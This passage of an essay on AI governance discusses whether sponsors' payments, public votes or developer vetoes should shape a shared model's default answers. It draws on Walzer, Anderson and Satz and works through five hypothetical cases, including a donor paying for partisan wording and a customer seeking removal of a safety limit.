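Keat agrees with much of Sagoff's criticism but thinks the division is too neat. People can also value consumption as citizens, because they want others to enjoy it. The students might have answered differently if Sagoff had reminded them of the other people who would like to ski. Citizens could also decide, after public debate, to let willingness to pay settle certain questions. By the same reasoning, a representative panel might agree that subscribers' preferences should determine how much code a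 model explains, but not how it describes a political party.

Philosophers have suggested several reasons for keeping some things off the market. Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that money should not buy goods such as political office or a court's verdict, which belong to other spheres of life. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people properly value different goods in different ways, and that markets respond to what people want, whatever their reasons. Debra Satz, in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), objected to markets in which people know too little or are too vulnerable to protect themselves, and to those that cause extreme harm or undermine people's standing as equals.

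Satz's test is especially useful for AI because it doesn't depend on which sphere a chatbot's answer belongs to. Walzer's argument clearly covers political answers, but people could argue at length about where medical advice belongs. Under Satz's test, a drug company's paying for a gentler warning is objectionable because patients don't know about the payment and the gentler warning could injure them.

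Some defaults may also be unsuitable for a popular vote. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should train for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within those limits, models could vary in language, register, conventions and many legitimate trade-offs between values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also rejects preferences as the basic target of alignment. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that training a model to win a pool of raters' approval aligns it with the rating procedure, not necessarily with justice.

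The floor will not settle every dispute. Accuracy rules out a false statement about a tax, but it doesn't determine which true statement should come first. Lawfulness is harder to apply in a country that bans criticism of its government. But a fixed floor does identify some things that neither a sponsor nor a majority should be able to change, such as whether a model's answers disclose that a drug can cause strokes.

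### Five hypothetical cases

A hospital chain might offer to pay for better medical accuracy. Prices alone are a poor guide to its value, because patients can't put a value on a drug interaction they have never heard of. O'Neill makes a similar point in a review of Sagoff's *The Economy of the Earth*. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets make good use of knowledge scattered among many people, but O'Neill replies that experts hold some important knowledge that nobody could expect every buyer to absorb. A public vote would have the same weakness, so the chain's expertise could be very useful.

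The developer should probably accept the money but keep control of the standard. It could have independent doctors check the answers, and test whether the model had become more likely to recommend treatments the chain sells. The chain may still skew which subjects are covered, for instance by funding 10,000 questions on profitable heart surgery and none on sickle cell disease. That is a reason for the developer to spend more of its own money on neglected diseases, but not to leave the answers on heart surgery worse than they could be.

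Suppose a political party's donor offers to pay a developer to have its model call an inheritance tax a "death tax". Both names are recognisable, so an accuracy test might not detect the change. The payment shows how much the donor wants the phrase but gives no reason to use it. This differs from the advertisements donors already buy, because viewers know that an advertisement comes from one side, while a chatbot's phrase would seem to be the developer's own neutral wording. A rival donor could bid for different wording, but people with no rich donor would have no influence over the wording. Equal votes would not be much better, since the larger party could then name the tax. The developer could instead use the tax's legal name and explain the political labels when they are relevant.

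A disability group raises a $50,000 bounty for answers that work well with screen readers. This has more in its favour than the donor's offer, because poor accessibility can shut people out of a service and a fix may barely inconvenience other users. The members' contributions are also some evidence of how much the change matters to them, especially if many of them have low incomes. Yet if that is reason enough to make the change, they should not have to pay for it. The developer could accept the bounty to speed up the work, and fund similar work from its own budget for groups that have not raised one.

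Disabled people's needs can conflict. A blind user may want a detailed description of a chart, while a user with dyslexia wants less text. A setting would help each of them if they can find and use the menu it's in, but the default matters most for people who can't.

The speakers of a small language cannot pay for training data, so their willingness to pay may be close to zero even if better data would let them use the model for school or medical questions for the first time. They would also lose a simple vote to the speakers of almost any larger language. A developer that looks only at its current users will underestimate the demand, because few people use a model that works poorly in their language. A community without Iceland's connections has at least as good a claim to help as Iceland had, and it needs a budget that doesn't depend on what it can pay.

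In the last case, a large customer wants the developer to remove a safety limit from the shared model. Suppose this would earn the customer $50 million a year but add a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, twice the customer's gain. The customer could not pay for the disaster, and most victims would have had no part in the deal. Krier, who favours settling most conflicts by bargaining, says that people cannot bargain over such risks and that the state has to set absolute limits.

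Not every safety limit prevents a catastrophe. A security firm may have a good reason to want a model that can attack the firm's own computers, and a public health agency may need answers that the default settings block for the public. The developer can consider offering such customers a restricted copy, with checks on who uses it. The price a customer offers doesn't affect how dangerous the copy is, so the same checks should apply to a university that can pay very little.

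### Comparing possible rules

The simplest rule is to let customers pay for their own versions but not for changes to the default. This would stop the party donor from changing everyone's answers and the large customer from removing the shared safety limit, while still letting a company have its own tone. It also fits Krier's essay, in which people customise their agents within limits set by law and the provider. But if the hospital chain kept its improvements to itself, patients elsewhere would get worse medical answers. A separate copy can also harm people who never use it, and the rule doesn't help speakers of the small language.

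Disclosure would let journalists, rivals and users look for bias. But paid comparisons used in training may affect thousands of answers, so the developer cannot simply label one sentence as sponsored. It could instead publish a register of each sponsor, the sum paid, the subject and the instructions to annotators, with sample answers from before and after the training. This would deter sponsors who depend on secrecy but not those happy to buy influence openly, and few users would read the register.

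A cap limits sponsors' influence however much they spend. In the earlier example of sponsored feedback, a sponsor could reverse a majority of size p by supplying more than 1 − 1/(2p) of all comparisons on the question. That is 29% for a 70% majority, 9% for a 55% majority and 4% for a 52% majority. A 10% cap would protect majorities of about 56% or more but not narrower ones. The cap also has to cover all sponsors together, since three who each supplied 10% for the same side could overturn a 70% majority. Even a small permitted share would be too much if the sponsor was paying for false medical answers. And a cap on all sponsored work would needlessly limit the hospital chain's tests, which don't need to favour any answer.

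Equal credits remove the direct advantage of wealth. Suppose a developer divides a $100 million data budget equally among a billion people, and 400,000 of them speak the small language. Their share is $40,000, enough for about 3,300 hours of annotation at $12 an hour. If only current users receive credits and 10,000 speakers use the model, their share falls to $1,000, or about 83 hours, so the developer would have to count potential users too. Equal credits also give a small disabled group little power against a large majority. They are not a suitable way to decide whether a medical claim is true or a safety limit is necessary.

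A developer veto could also protect the shared safety limit from the large customer. It would go further than a ban on paid changes, because it could block a false claim even if a majority wanted it. But a veto can't create training data for a language that nobody has funded, and it gives the final say to the staff whose influence worried the supporters of payment. It is also least reliable when the customer is important enough to threaten the developer's revenue. The developer could make it harder to give in by publishing its fixed limits before negotiating and letting people outside the sales team decide on exceptions.
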